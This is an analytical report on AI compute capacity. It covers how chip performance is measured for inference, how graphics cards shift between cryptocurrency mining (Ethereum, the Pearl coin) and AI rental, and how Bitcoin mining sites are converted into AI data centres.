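The software change, which a blogger had suggested, works because Nvidia throttled fused multiply-add but not the separate instructions for multiplying and adding. Chips normally use fused multiply-add in matrix multiplication to do each multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single instruction. When Xing told the compiler to avoid it, the card needed two instructions instead of one, so it reached half its design speed in FP32, about 16 times faster than before. Nothing comparable worked for FP64, which stayed at about 3% of the design speed in the plotted results (Xing's text gives one sixty-fourth, which does not match them), so the card is useless for most scientific simulation.

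Nvidia left memory speed intact because Ethereum mining depended on it, but fitted only 8 gigabytes, against 40 or 80 on an A100. Xing therefore ran a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the results with those expected of an A100 scaled down to the card's size. Even after the software change, the card processed prompts at 14% to 45% of the expected speed and generated text at 39% to 78%. The change sped up compressed versions of the model, to up to 2.3 times the original speed on prompts, but did not speed up the 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Xing suspects that programs cannot use the card's tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication that give an A100 most of its AI speed. In half of the tests, the card generated at least as much text per watt as expected of an A100.

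This is one card and one very small model. Larger jobs would be harder, because the card's connection to the computer carries only about one gigabyte a second, so several cards could not share a big model efficiently. PyTorch also cannot use the card's full FP16 speed. Xing thinks custom code could get round this limit, as could cracking Nvidia's driver, though that would be legally risky.

Even a perfect fix would add little to the world's AI compute. Xing estimated from Nvidia's reported mining revenue that it sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of these cards. If each matched an A100, which counts as 0.3 H100-equivalents, 37,000 of them would add about 11,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Xing thinks the sales estimates are much too low, but ten times as many cards would still add less than 1%.

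### One number for many tasks

American export rules limited the arithmetic speed of chips sold to China, so Nvidia cut arithmetic speed in the H20, its chip for that market, but kept the memory fast. As a result, the H100 is far better than the H20 at processing a prompt and slightly worse at generating the response.

Suppose each chip runs a 70-billion-parameter model in 8-bit numbers, which takes up 70 gigabytes. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1,400 trillion operations. For each token of the answer, the chip reads the 70 gigabytes once. The published peak speeds give these times for a single user:

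| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory speed | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| Memory size | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Time to process a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Time to generate a 1,000-token answer | 20.9 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

An H100 processes prompts 6.7 times as fast as an H20, but an H20 generates text 1.2 times as fast as an H100. Moving 100,000 H20s from processing prompts to generating text would take them from matching 15,000 H100s at the same task to matching 119,000. Their H100-equivalent count would stay at 15,000.

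These are upper limits, and real services handle many users at once. The chip can use each pass through the parameters for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. By the same calculation, the H100 generates text faster than the H20 once more than about 44 users share a chip, provided their conversations fit in the H100's remaining 10 gigabytes of memory. Long conversations would not fit, but the H20 has 26 gigabytes left.

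Such reversals also appear in benchmarks. In the MLPerf results listed in Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, the B300, a Blackwell chip in an eight-chip server, generated about 30% more text per chip than the GB200 in a 72-chip rack on the language model DeepSeek R1. But it was 11% slower on Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Different companies ran some of these tests with different software, so the chips may not account for the whole difference.

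*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced a second Epoch AI measure for inference in November. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running agents. A coding agent builds up a long record of what it has read and done, which grows past 100,000 tokens in the coding sessions used by Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* benchmark. The chip keeps the processed record in memory and calculates only what is new. Epoch AI's standard request has 262,000 tokens in memory and about 1,000 new ones, so performance depends heavily on memory.

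Epoch AI reported that, by this measure, agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the 90% range for the first figure is 4.2 to 5.1, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of 8-bit compute. Blackwell chips can therefore do about 2.7 times as much agentic work per H100-equivalent of 8-bit compute as the other chips.

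The type of chip matters when a company moves chips from training to inference. Suppose it moves 100,000 H100-equivalents to running agents. If the chips are H200s, each counting as one H100, it gets the agentic capacity of 100,000 H200s. If they are GB300s, each counting as about 2.5 H100s as the GB200 does, it has moved only about 40,000 chips. But in Epoch AI's model one GB300 can do as much agentic work as eight H200s, so the company gets the agentic capacity of about 320,000 H200s.

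The eightfold ratio between the GB300 and the H200 comes from a hardware model that ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked the model with Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 reached about half of its predicted speed. The ratio still holds if an H200 also reaches half of its predicted speed, but it is lower if more mature software brings the H200 closer to its limit.

Nvidia reported a higher ratio, with its GB300 racks running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200 systems. With Epoch AI's power figures for Blackwell chips and H100s, this works out to nearly 30 times as many agents per chip. This is the seller's best case, on a single model. A GB300 could reasonably count as 2.5, 8 or nearly 30 H200s, depending on the task and on who is measuring.

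Even for one machine and one kind of task, total output and response speed depend on how many requests are handled at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes MLPerf results for a system of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. With 1,536 requests at a time, the system generated about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests it generated about 800, or 161 for each user. A comparison that requires fast answers can therefore give a very different result from one that counts total output. This probably explains much of the spread in estimates for Rubin. Epoch AI's model puts a Rubin chip at about 2.2 GB300s for agentic inference. According to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, Nvidia reported a more than tenfold gain per watt at equal response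 speed in preliminary tests, but only up to a twofold gain per chip in training.

The growth rates of agentic capacity and 8-bit compute are likely to move closer together. A GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of an H200, but a Rubin chip has only 2.2 times that of a GB300. Epoch AI expects slower growth, and the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. A forecast that agentic capacity will keep growing 1.8 times as fast as 8-bit compute, as it did in the year to mid-2026, would treat a one-time jump between chip generations as a continuing trend.

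## Graphics cards between cryptocurrency mining and AI

The income that graphics cards can earn from mining has changed abruptly twice in recent years. In September 2022 Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped paying miners, and millions of cards lost their main income in a day. In spring 2026 Pearl began paying for matrix multiplication, and cards moved into mining. Neither change moved much capacity into or out of AI, although the Ethereum fleet had enormous nominal computing capacity.

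### The Ethereum fleet

Ethereum miners competed with gamers for the same cards for years, and outsiders could not tell from Nvidia's accounts who was buying. In May 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that in two quarters of 2017 Nvidia had reported strong growth in gaming revenue without telling investors that mining accounted for a significant part of it. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case shows that the division that sells a chip is not a reliable guide to how the chip is used.

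During the next mining boom, in 2021, Nvidia tried to sell different cards to miners and gamers. It sold the CMP cards to miners and fitted most new gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their Ethereum mining speed. By May 2022 miners could remove the limit completely, four months before Ethereum ended mining.

Ethereum's hash rate is a better guide to the size of the mining fleet than Nvidia's sales. In its last weeks of mining, the network made about 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, makes about 48 million, according to *Pearl PRL Network Hashrate* (2026), a page run by the mining-pool operator Kryptex. The network's rate was therefore equal to that of about 19 million RTX 3060s. The actual number of machines is uncertain, because top cards were more than twice as fast, older ones were slower, and some miners used ASICs built for Ethereum.

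An RTX 3060 has about a twentieth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 19 million of them amount to nearly 1 million H100-equivalents. The total stock of AI chips was probably smaller than that at the time. Working back from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at Epoch AI's long-run growth rate of 3.3 times a year, gives about 0.6 million at the end of 2022.

Much of this capacity was of little use for AI, however. Nvidia first put matrix circuits into gaming cards in 2018, AMD's gaming cards of the period had none, and many miners were still running older cards from both companies. Most of the newer cards also had too little memory to run anything larger than an image generator or a small language model.

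The timing was also bad, because Ethereum stopped mining on 15 September 2022 and few people wanted to rent a gaming card for AI before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Other coins could not absorb the fleet either. Ethereum had been paying miners about 13,000 coins a day, worth roughly $21 million. The biggest coin that the same cards could mine afterwards, Ethereum Classic, paid about $0.6 million a day. Because the reward does not grow when more cards join, Ethereum Classic had room for only about 3% of the fleet at the old earnings per card. Most of the remaining cards had to go to gamers or stand idle, but nobody counted how many were in each group.

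### What the mining companies did

About a year after Ethereum mining ended, the Canadian company Hive Blockchain was running an AI service on 500 of its roughly 38,000 graphics cards, or 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI*. It expected the service to bring in about $1 million a year, which is about $2,000 per card, or 23 cents per card per hour. Hive kept some of the other cards mining smaller coins. The company had lost $236.4 million in its previous financial year, largely because the bitcoin price fell.

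Hive looked for customers that the big cloud companies neglected, or that wanted to keep their data away from public chatbots. According to Tom's Hardware, former miners found customers among universities, start-ups and small developers, partly because the largest providers were sometimes close to capacity. But some older cards were of little use for AI, so miners who wanted to expand in that business had to buy new ones.

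If all owners had moved the same 1.3% of their cards to AI, they would have added about 250,000 RTX 3060-equivalents, or some 13,000 H100-equivalents. This is only an illustration, since most miners lacked Hive's engineers and sales team, though a small owner could list a card on a rental marketplace without either.

Hut 8, another Canadian miner, also moved its cards to other computing work after Ethereum mining ended. It started a larger AI rental business in September 2024 with 1,000 new H100s. Hive announced in late 2024 that it was buying about 750 H100s and H200s for $30 million.

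CoreWeave had started much earlier. Its founders set it up in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, an Ethereum miner, and began renting out graphics cards in 2019, when mining paid badly. It then bought Nvidia's data-centre chips in large numbers, and by the end of 2024 it ran more than 250,000 GPUs. CoreWeave is a common and good example of a miner that became an AI company, but the chips behind its growth were new. Its mining business probably contributed experience of running hot machines on cheap power, and a relationship with Nvidia.

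### Pearl and its two-for-one promise

By 2026 small developers were renting many gaming cards, so a new coin could draw cards away from paying customers. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026) describes the coin that did so. Omri Weinstein, a complexity theorist who runs Pearl Research Labs, and his colleagues had designed a form of mining based on matrix multiplication. The miner chooses two matrices and commits to them by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The program then derives random noise from the hash, adds it to the matrices and multiplies them. If the hash of the product falls below the network's target, the miner wins the block. Because of the noise, a miner gains nothing by choosing matrices that are easy to multiply, such as all zeros.

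In principle, the matrices could come from an AI model answering a customer's request, so one calculation would produce both an answer and a chance of earning coins. Weinstein and his co-authors claim that the mining adds almost no computation to the multiplication. Basu estimates that coupling mining to a working inference program would lower a card's hash rate by 10% to 30%. If either is right, the owner of a card that already serves AI customers should be able to mine without giving up that work.

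Together AI, a company that rents out AI chips and runs open models for customers, announced a partnership with Pearl on 15 May 2026. It began offering a version of Google's Gemma model at more than 25% below its usual price, and expected Pearl's coins to make up the difference. Philpot treats this as the case where mining and inference share a calculation. Basu argues that Together AI's chips do the inference separately from the mining, and that the coins only pay for the discount.

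Even if the coupling works, it cannot matter much to AI companies, because the payout is fixed. At its designed pace, Pearl's network paid out about $0.9 million a day in early June. Split across the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, that would be less than 6 cents a day each, while an H100 rented for at least $35 a day.

Most of the miners had no AI customers. They rented RTX 4090s and 5090s on marketplaces for well under a dollar an hour, used them to mine, and kept the difference between the value of the coins and the rent. A card could therefore move from AI to mining without its owner deciding anything, because the owner was still renting it out and only the tenant had changed.

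### What Basu measured

Basu estimated the size of the Pearl network from its hash rate, which was about 24 exahashes (24 × 10¹⁸ guesses) a second at the end of May 2026. An RTX 3090, a large gaming card from 2020, makes about 75 trillion guesses a second, so the network's hash rate equalled that of about 320,000 such cards. At 350 watts each, that many cards would draw 112 megawatts.

Basu then used vast.ai's public price history to see how the miners had affected the rental market, comparing the months before Pearl's launch with the period after it.

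| Card | Hourly rent before | Hourly rent after | Share of cards in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $0.05 | $0.09 | 56% → 92% |
| RTX A4000 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 47% → 87% |
| RTX 3080 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 49% → 95% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 60% → 97% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.34 | $0.51 | 64% → 97% |
| Average of budget cards | | +38% | 57% → 94% |

AI demand was growing at the same time, so some of the increase would have happened without Pearl. To separate the two effects, Basu used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Rents for budget cards rose by 38%, while rents for H100s and H200s, which Basu took to be much less affected by mining, rose by 15%. Basu attributes 15 percentage points of the budget cards' increase to general AI demand and the remaining 23 to Pearl.

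The method works only if Pearl did not affect the comparison group, but it did affect H100s. Pearl's official pool, a group of miners who combine their guesses and share the coins, accepted only H100s and H200s, according to Philpot. By Basu's own calculations, mining with an H100 rented at the lowest price also earned 9% more than the rent. If miners bid up H100 rents, Pearl caused part of the 15% rise, and the 23-point estimate is too low.

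The estimate could also be too high. The subtraction assumes that without Pearl, rents for both groups would have risen by the same percentage, which economists call parallel trends. Basu supports this with six months of flat prices for budget cards before the mining rush, but those prices don't show how rents for data-centre chips were moving. If AI developers who could not afford H100s were turning to cheaper cards that spring, rents for budget cards would have risen faster even without Pearl. The 23-point estimate is therefore a reasonable central guess, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

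Basu is also unclear about which weeks the 38% covers, describing it in one place as the rise in the two weeks after 15 May, when the popular mining program alpha-miner came out, and in another as the rise since the coin's launch. For the RTX 3090, the rise was 31% over the longer period but 90% over the two weeks.

Sources disagree on the coin's launch date. Basu puts it in about March and says the launch caused a gradual rise in the use of RTX 3090s, from 57% to 77%. Philpot gives 27 April, and Tom's Hardware also reported a late-April launch. If they are right, a good part of the rise came before anyone could mine the coin. The length of the chain fits Basu's date better. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* gives 76,855 blocks on 22 June, which would have taken 96 days at Basu's rate of 800 blocks a day, implying a launch in mid-March. But blocks could have come faster in the early weeks,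 so the chain's length does not settle the date.

The best evidence that Pearl raised rents is the jump after 15 May, which does not depend on the launch date. RTX 3090 rents had been flat for six months, but after 15 May use rose above 95% within days and rents nearly doubled in two weeks. Rents for the RTX 3080, 4080 and 4090 rose by 46% to 48% after the same date. General growth in AI demand is unlikely to have raised rents so suddenly and for so many models at once.

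### Idle cards and displaced users

The share of cards in use rose from 57% to 94% while prices rose by 38%. The number of cards rented out therefore rose by 65%, or about 1.7% for each 1% rise in price. Basu describes the market's response as having "near-unit elasticity", but this compares a rise in use measured in percentage points (37) with a rise in price measured in per cent (38). The response also could not continue, because once 94% of the cards are in use there is almost nothing left to rent, and further demand can only raise the price.

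Of every 100 budget cards on vast.ai, 57 were rented before the rush and 94 afterwards, so about 37 idle cards came into use. If all the earlier renters stayed, mining took no capacity from them and only raised their rent. Some probably left, since the price of 100 card-hours rose from $15 to $21, but these figures don't measure how many.

Basu puts the cost at about $600,000 a year, multiplying 2,000 machines by a base rent of $0.15 an hour, the 23% rise and the 8,760 hours in a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (2026) presented this as a burden on independent researchers. The figure is too high for that, because it assumes that all the machines are rented all year and includes the roughly 740 that the miners themselves were renting. For the 57% of machines that already had tenants, the extra rent is about $345,000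 a year. Most of that is a transfer from tenants to the cards' owners rather than pure waste, as Basu calls it.

Even if each of the 740 machines held eight cards, they would make up only about 2% of a network equivalent to 320,000 cards. Basu could observe prices on Vast.ai, but the great majority of Pearl's computing power must have come from elsewhere, such as other rental companies, home computers and old mining rigs. It is unknown whether those cards were previously used for AI, used for games or idle.

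### Who was mining, and what they earned

Basu's data on the miners cover 8,012 workers, or connected machines, belonging to the 15 biggest miners in AlphaPool, a pool with about 21% of the network's hash rate. Basu inferred each worker's card from its speed. About a quarter were as slow as an RTX 3060 or 3070, 35% were in the range of an RTX 3090 or an A100, and only 3.6% were at least as fast as an H100.

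These workers account for a smaller share of the network's hashrate than the 21% suggests. Even if nearly all of them ran at the top of their speed class, they would total only about 1.5 exahashes a second, or 6%. The classification is also rough, because a worker can be a rig with several cards, and a rig of eight RTX 3060 Tis would look like an H100.

Pearl can also be mined on AMD chips, despite its reputation as a coin for Nvidia cards. Basu wrote a miner that ran 3.2 times as fast on AMD's MI300X as the standard program did on an RTX 3090. The MI300X is rated at 1.3 H100-equivalents and the RTX 3090 at roughly a seventh of one, so the MI300X should be about nine times as fast. Better software could probably close much of the gap, and then any data-centre chip could mine Pearl if the coin's price were high enough.

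The most awkward result in Basu's study is that its own mining earned at most a quarter of what its earnings table implies. Basu ran the standard mining software for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, spent about $5.70 on rent and received 1.2477 coins. That rent covers 20 to 34 card-hours at the $0.17 to $0.28 an hour Basu paid. The table gives an RTX 3090 0.26 coins an hour, so the cards should have earned between 5 and 9 coins.

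Pools pay out in arrears and hold back small balances, so a short session may look worse than steady mining would. But if the payout were typical, people renting an RTX 3090 to mine Pearl would have lost most of what they spent, and it would be hard to explain why so many were doing it. Basu also reports a loss of $5.44 on the session, which implies a coin price of about $0.21, but the same table lists $0.76, which would make the loss $4.75.

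Basu also calculates that the network was close to equilibrium, with miners taking in 1.06 times what they paid in rent. The calculation uses 800 blocks a day, but Pearl's software aims for one every 194 seconds, or 445 a day, according to Suprnova's *Pearl (PRL)*. Blocks come faster than that only while miners are joining and the network has not yet adjusted. On 3 June they came every 136 seconds, or 635 a day (Kryptex, 2026). The table shows Basu's ratio at these block rates, with the coin price kept at $0.76 and the rent bill at $1.54 million a day.

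| Blocks a day | Daily payout | Payout divided by rent |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (Basu) | $1.63 million | 1.06 |
| 635 (pace on 3 June) | $1.29 million | 0.84 |
| 445 (target) | $0.90 million | 0.59 |

Miners who paid Basu's assumed $0.20 an hour therefore faced losses as soon as the blocks slowed down. Those who owned their cards and paid only for electricity still made a good profit.

Some miners may have accepted losses because they expected the coin to rise. Basu compares mining to buying an option on a very volatile asset. This is not quite convincing, since whenever mining runs at a loss, someone who wants the coin would get more for the same money by buying it. The comparison makes more sense if the coin is hard to buy. Philpot notes that in early June Pearl traded only on minor exchanges, where a large order would have pushed up the price.

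### Pearl's share of AI compute

Pearlonomics' *PRL Live Production Cost* relies on estimates that an H100 makes 500 to 620 trillion Pearl guesses a second. At 600 trillion, matching the network's late-May rate of 24 exahashes a second would take about 40,000 H100s. Converting the 320,000 RTX 3090s by their peak 8-bit speed instead gives about 46,000, so the figure does not depend much on the method.

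If 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, Pearl's 40,000 were 0.25% of the total. If chips start operating two quarters after they are sold, the total was 12 million and Pearl's share was 0.33%. Its share of electricity was higher because old gaming cards are inefficient. The same 112 megawatts could have run about 77,000 H100s and their surrounding equipment.

Most of that 0.25% was never part of the AI stock, because Epoch AI does not count gaming cards. In Basu's sample, workers as fast as an H100 supplied roughly 15% of the computing power. If the whole network had the same mix, about 6,000 H100s were mining, or 0.04% of the running total. The mix may differ in other pools, especially the official one with its H100s and H200s, and some workers in the RTX 3090 class may have been A100s. But even if every Pearl miner had used a data-centre chip, a forecast that ignored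 the episode would have been off by 0.25%.

### Earnings up to November 2026

Pearl's price has ranged from $0.14 to $2.46, according to CoinGecko, and the network has grown and shrunk with it. The next table gives four readings. The payout assumes 445 blocks a day, and the last two columns convert the network's hash rate into H100s, at 600 trillion guesses a second each. The price and hash rate in the third row, from August or later, come from MiningBoard's *Price vs Profitability*.

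| Date in 2026 | Coin price | Network, exahashes a second | Daily payout | Network in H100s | Daily payout per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $0.76 | 26.7 | $0.90 million | 45,000 | $20 |
| 22 June | $0.56 | 29.1 | $0.66 million | 49,000 | $14 |
| August or later | $0.27 | 25.6 | About $0.3 million | 43,000 | $7 |
| 14 November | $1.54 | 83.7 | $1.49 million | 139,000 | $11 |

The hash rate reached 45.5 exahashes on 19 July, according to Kryptex, so the network lost more than 40% of its capacity at some point before recovering. More machines would probably have kept running on a network of ASICs.

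However, the hash rate fits a fixed reward only loosely. Between 22 June and the low reading, the payout fell by more than half, while the hash rate fell by only 12%. From June to November, the payout rose 2.3-fold and the hash rate 2.9-fold. Miners who own their cards can keep mining through a slump as long as they cover their electricity, and newcomers take time to hear of a rally. The growth must have come from more machines rather than faster software, because the revenue that MiningBoard lists for an RTX 5090 implies about 305 trillion guesses a second in both June and November.

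The November network, at 139,000 H100s, is 3.5 times the size Basu measured. The stock of AI chips has also grown, to perhaps 40 million running H100-equivalents if sales continued at the pace of recent years, so Pearl's share is still about a third of one percent.

The growth is odd, because renting out any common model of card now earns far more than mining with it. MiningBoard publishes both figures, with mining income given after electricity costs at $0.10 a kilowatt-hour.

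| Card | Mining, 22 June | AI rental, 22 June | Mining, 14 November | AI rental, 14 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | – | – | $8.77 | $38.45 |
| RTX 5090 | $5.71 | $12.39 | $3.94 | $10.70 |
| RTX 4090 | $4.08 | $5.61 | $2.80 | $7.82 |
| RTX 5080 | $2.85 | $5.79 | $1.98 | $4.98 |
| RTX 4080 | $2.07 | $4.04 | $1.37 | $4.57 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $1.95 | $4.95 | $1.34 | $5.50 |

The rental figures seem to assume that the card is always rented, since $38.45 a day for an H100 is $1.60 an hour, close to the lowest price on vast.ai in May. If so, mining earns the owner of an RTX 5090 more than renting only if the card would be rented less than 37% of the time. For an H100 SXM, the version used in large servers, the threshold is 23%. Typical occupancy is well above both. Individual entries can be wrong, however. In June MiningBoard listed an RTX 4070 Super at $12.27 a day in rental income,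 more than three times as much as the faster RTX 4070 Ti.

Mining income per card fell by about 30% between June and November, while rental income rose for the RTX 4090, 4080 and 5070 Ti and fell for the 5090 and 5080. If miners had still been setting rents, as they seem to have done for a few weeks in May, rents should have fallen along with mining income. AI customers were probably setting rents again by November.

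Renting graphics cards to mine coins, the trade that started the rush, is no longer profitable either. A tenant paying $38 a day for an H100 would get about $11 in coins. The people still mining must therefore mostly be those who can't get rental income from their cards. The June list hints at this. On an RTX 4060, a cheap card with 8 gigabytes of memory, renting paid $0.75 a day and mining $0.64, and MiningBoard had no rental figure for seven of the 30 cards. AI customers pay less for smaller or older cards, so mining makes more sense on them.

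Data-centre chips can be in the same position. Mike San Miguel, who sells GPUs for Luxor, a mining company, told an interviewer that Pearl best suits chips that lack the fast networking needed for large training runs and have little place in the AI rental market. Mining needs little memory, storage or network capacity. San Miguel has an interest in selling such machines, but his description fits the calculation a miner would make. Someone who has already bought an H100 that no customer wants this week gains $9 a day by mining, which puts a low floor under the value of the idle chip.

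San Miguel also thought it an open question whether anyone would buy hardware specifically for Pearl. In autumn 2026, almost certainly no one would have bought new gaming cards for that purpose. By September the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States cost more than $5,000, up from a launch price of $1,999, and buyers were putting them into AI servers in bulk, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). At November's rate of $3.94 a day, mining would take about three and a half years to earn back the price of such a card, compared with about 15 months if AI customers rented it around the clock.

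## Bitcoin mining sites that become AI data centres

The owner of a graphics card can switch it between mining and AI in minutes. Bitcoin-mining ASICs compute only SHA-256, so a company converting its mine to AI has to replace them with accelerators. The company keeps the land, the permits, the power contract, the substation and sometimes the buildings.

The power connection is usually the most valuable part of a mining site. Grid operators can take years to approve a new one for a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin network has its first quarterly hashrate drop since 2020* (2026). Philpot's *From ASICs to GPUs* reports that the largest cloud companies' data-centre capacity is sold out until 2028 or 2029, so a miner with megawatts already under contract has power that AI companies cannot quickly get elsewhere.

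### What has to change on the site

A bitcoin mine needs little besides electricity, racks and moving air. Workers can install ASICs and have them mining within days, and if the power fails for an hour, the owner loses an hour's income. AI customers expect near-continuous service, and many want a Tier 3 data centre, which has spare power and cooling systems and is allowed at most 1.6 hours of downtime a year.

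| Part of the site | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Land, substation, power contract | In place | Reused |
| Buildings | Sheds or containers, mostly air-cooled | Reused for some air-cooled chips, otherwise new |
| Cooling | Mostly fans | Liquid for the newest chips |
| Backup power | Little or none | Enough to ride out a grid failure |
| Network | Ordinary internet connection | Fibre, and fast links between servers |
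| Machines | ASICs | Accelerators, owned by the tenant or the site's operator |

Converting a mining site for AI is expensive. CoinShares, a cryptocurrency investment firm, estimates that a mining site costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and AI infrastructure costs $8 million to $15 million (Frances, 2026, in *Bitcoin News Today*). ForkLog's *Capitulation or evolution* (2026) also gives $8 million to $15 million per megawatt for a Tier 3 data centre. A conversion should cost somewhat less than a new building because the substation is already there, but the saving is probably small compared with the cost of cooling and backup power.

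Some miners spend less by putting air-cooled chips into the halls they already have. The miner IREN (2026) announced in May that it would install Nvidia's air-cooled Blackwell chips in 60 megawatts of existing buildings at Childress, Texas, and expected them to start running from early 2027. It is building liquid-cooled halls on the same campus for its bigger contract with Microsoft.

Even a conversion that goes well takes much longer than installing ASICs. Core Scientific, an American miner, signed its first hosting deals with CoreWeave in March and June 2024. By early March 2026 it had about 350 megawatts energised, and it planned to deliver the full 590 by early 2027, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million*. Philpot gives a typical lead time of nine months for colocation space and six to eighteen months for buying the hardware. A delay in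 the fibre, the building or the servers can also hold up the other two.

An operator that rents out chips instead of space also needs new skills. Mining machines connect to a pool and earn coins automatically, but serving AI customers takes software, support and sales staff. IREN nearly tripled its staff in the year to June 2026 and bought Mirantis, a cloud software company.

### What a megawatt earns

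TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) compared the revenue from one megawatt-hour of electricity in Bitcoin mining and in AI data centres, using figures from early September. TheEnergyMag is a trade publication owned by a consultancy for miners.

| Use of the electricity | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, S21 Pro | $113 |
| Bitcoin mining, S23 Hyd (newest model) | $179 |
| AI colocation, median | $175 |
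| AI cloud, median | $941 |

AI cloud brings in the most revenue because the operator also owns the chips, but that revenue has to pay for them. Bitdeer, a miner that also rents out AI chips, had the highest AI cloud revenue per megawatt-hour in the comparison, yet the business cost more to run than it brought in.

Colocation is the better comparison with mining, and its median rent is almost the same as the newest ASIC's revenue. But a colocation tenant often pays for electricity on top of the rent and signs for a decade or more, whereas a miner pays for electricity out of revenue that changes daily.

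Suppose a site pays $50 per megawatt-hour for electricity and runs S21 Pros. After electricity, mining earns about $63 per megawatt-hour, or $560,000 a year for each megawatt. A tenant who pays the median rent and the electricity bill brings in $1.53 million a year per megawatt. The owner gains about $1 million a year by converting, so at $8 million to $15 million per megawatt the conversion takes 8 to 15 years to pay for itself, before interest and maintenance. If the site's machines are old and only break even, the owner gains the whole $1.53 million and the conversion pays for itself in 5 to 10 years.

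At these rents, converting a site makes sense only if the tenant commits to stay for more than three years. Conversion is also easier to justify when the tenant shares the cost. Core Scientific (2025) reported capital spending of $244.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, of which CoreWeave paid $196.4 million.

Core Scientific's own figures are close to the median. Core Scientific (2026) reported that it was billing for 485 megawatts at the end of September, worth over $700 million a year, or about $165 per megawatt-hour. Its newer leases pay more. In July, Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD for about 530 megawatts, worth more than $14 billion in total, or roughly $200 per megawatt-hour.

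### Two companies that are leaving mining

When Core Scientific signed with CoreWeave in 2024, it presented AI hosting as an addition to its mining business. By December 2025 it was planning to stop mining by 2028. In November 2026 its chief financial officer said it would stop that quarter (Ng, 2026, *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges*). In the third quarter, colocation brought in $215.4 million, up from $15 million a year earlier, out of total revenue of $232.9 million. The company spent $985 million on construction, equipment and land that quarter, more than four times its revenue.

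IREN's average hash rate fell from 45.3 exahashes a second in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.8 a year later, according to The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). IREN aims to complete most of its move out of bitcoin mining by 31 December 2026. The next table shows its revenue over the period. The two rows for 2025 are partly calculated by subtraction from the annual totals that IREN (2026) published in August.

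| Quarter ended | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $233 million | $7 million |
| December 2025 | $167 million | $17 million |
| March 2026 | $111 million | $34 million |
| June 2026 | $67 million | $71 million |
| September 2026 | $28 million | About $200 million |

IREN's total revenue fell from $240 million to $137 million before it recovered, because the company removed mining machines months before the AI chips that replaced them brought in revenue. Other companies are still waiting for AI revenue to replace what they earned from mining. Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, shut down the last of its American mines in the second quarter of 2026 and had no AI revenue yet.

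IREN's mining revenue fell mostly because the company chose to mine less. It mined 402 bitcoins in the September 2026 quarter, 80% fewer than a year earlier, while its revenue per coin fell by about 39%, from $114,000 to $70,000.

IREN also wrote off $639 million of assets in the year to June 2026, mainly mining hardware. Core Scientific wrote down $266.5 million in the first quarter, citing the low bitcoin price and falling prices for used machines. Only other miners can use the machines. The investment firm VanEck (2026), which has exposure to bitcoin, expects many of the machines to end up with state-backed miners in countries with surplus hydropower or gas.

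### Why the Bitcoin network shrank

It would be easy to conclude from these companies that AI is draining the Bitcoin network. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) estimates that the publicly listed miners it tracks went from 368.3 exahashes a second in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 319.0 in the second quarter of 2026, a fall of 13.4%. The whole network fell by 10.6%, from 1,071 to 957. (The 21% in the title leaves out Bitdeer, which makes its own machines and was still growing fast.)

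Listed miners' hash rate fell by a larger percentage than the network's, as one would expect if AI were drawing them away from mining. But they accounted for only 49 of the 114 exahashes per second that the network lost. Other miners lost the rest, and few of them have the large sites or access to capital that AI tenants look for.

Not all of the listed companies' losses came from AI conversions either. Cango lost an estimated 28 exahashes in those six months while it retired inefficient machines, moved capacity to cheaper regions and leased some of its hash rate to others, which kept that part in the network. The listed companies other than Cango and Bitdeer lost about 40 exahashes, or 35% of the network's fall. That is a reasonable upper limit on the contribution of AI conversions, provided unlisted miners converted little.

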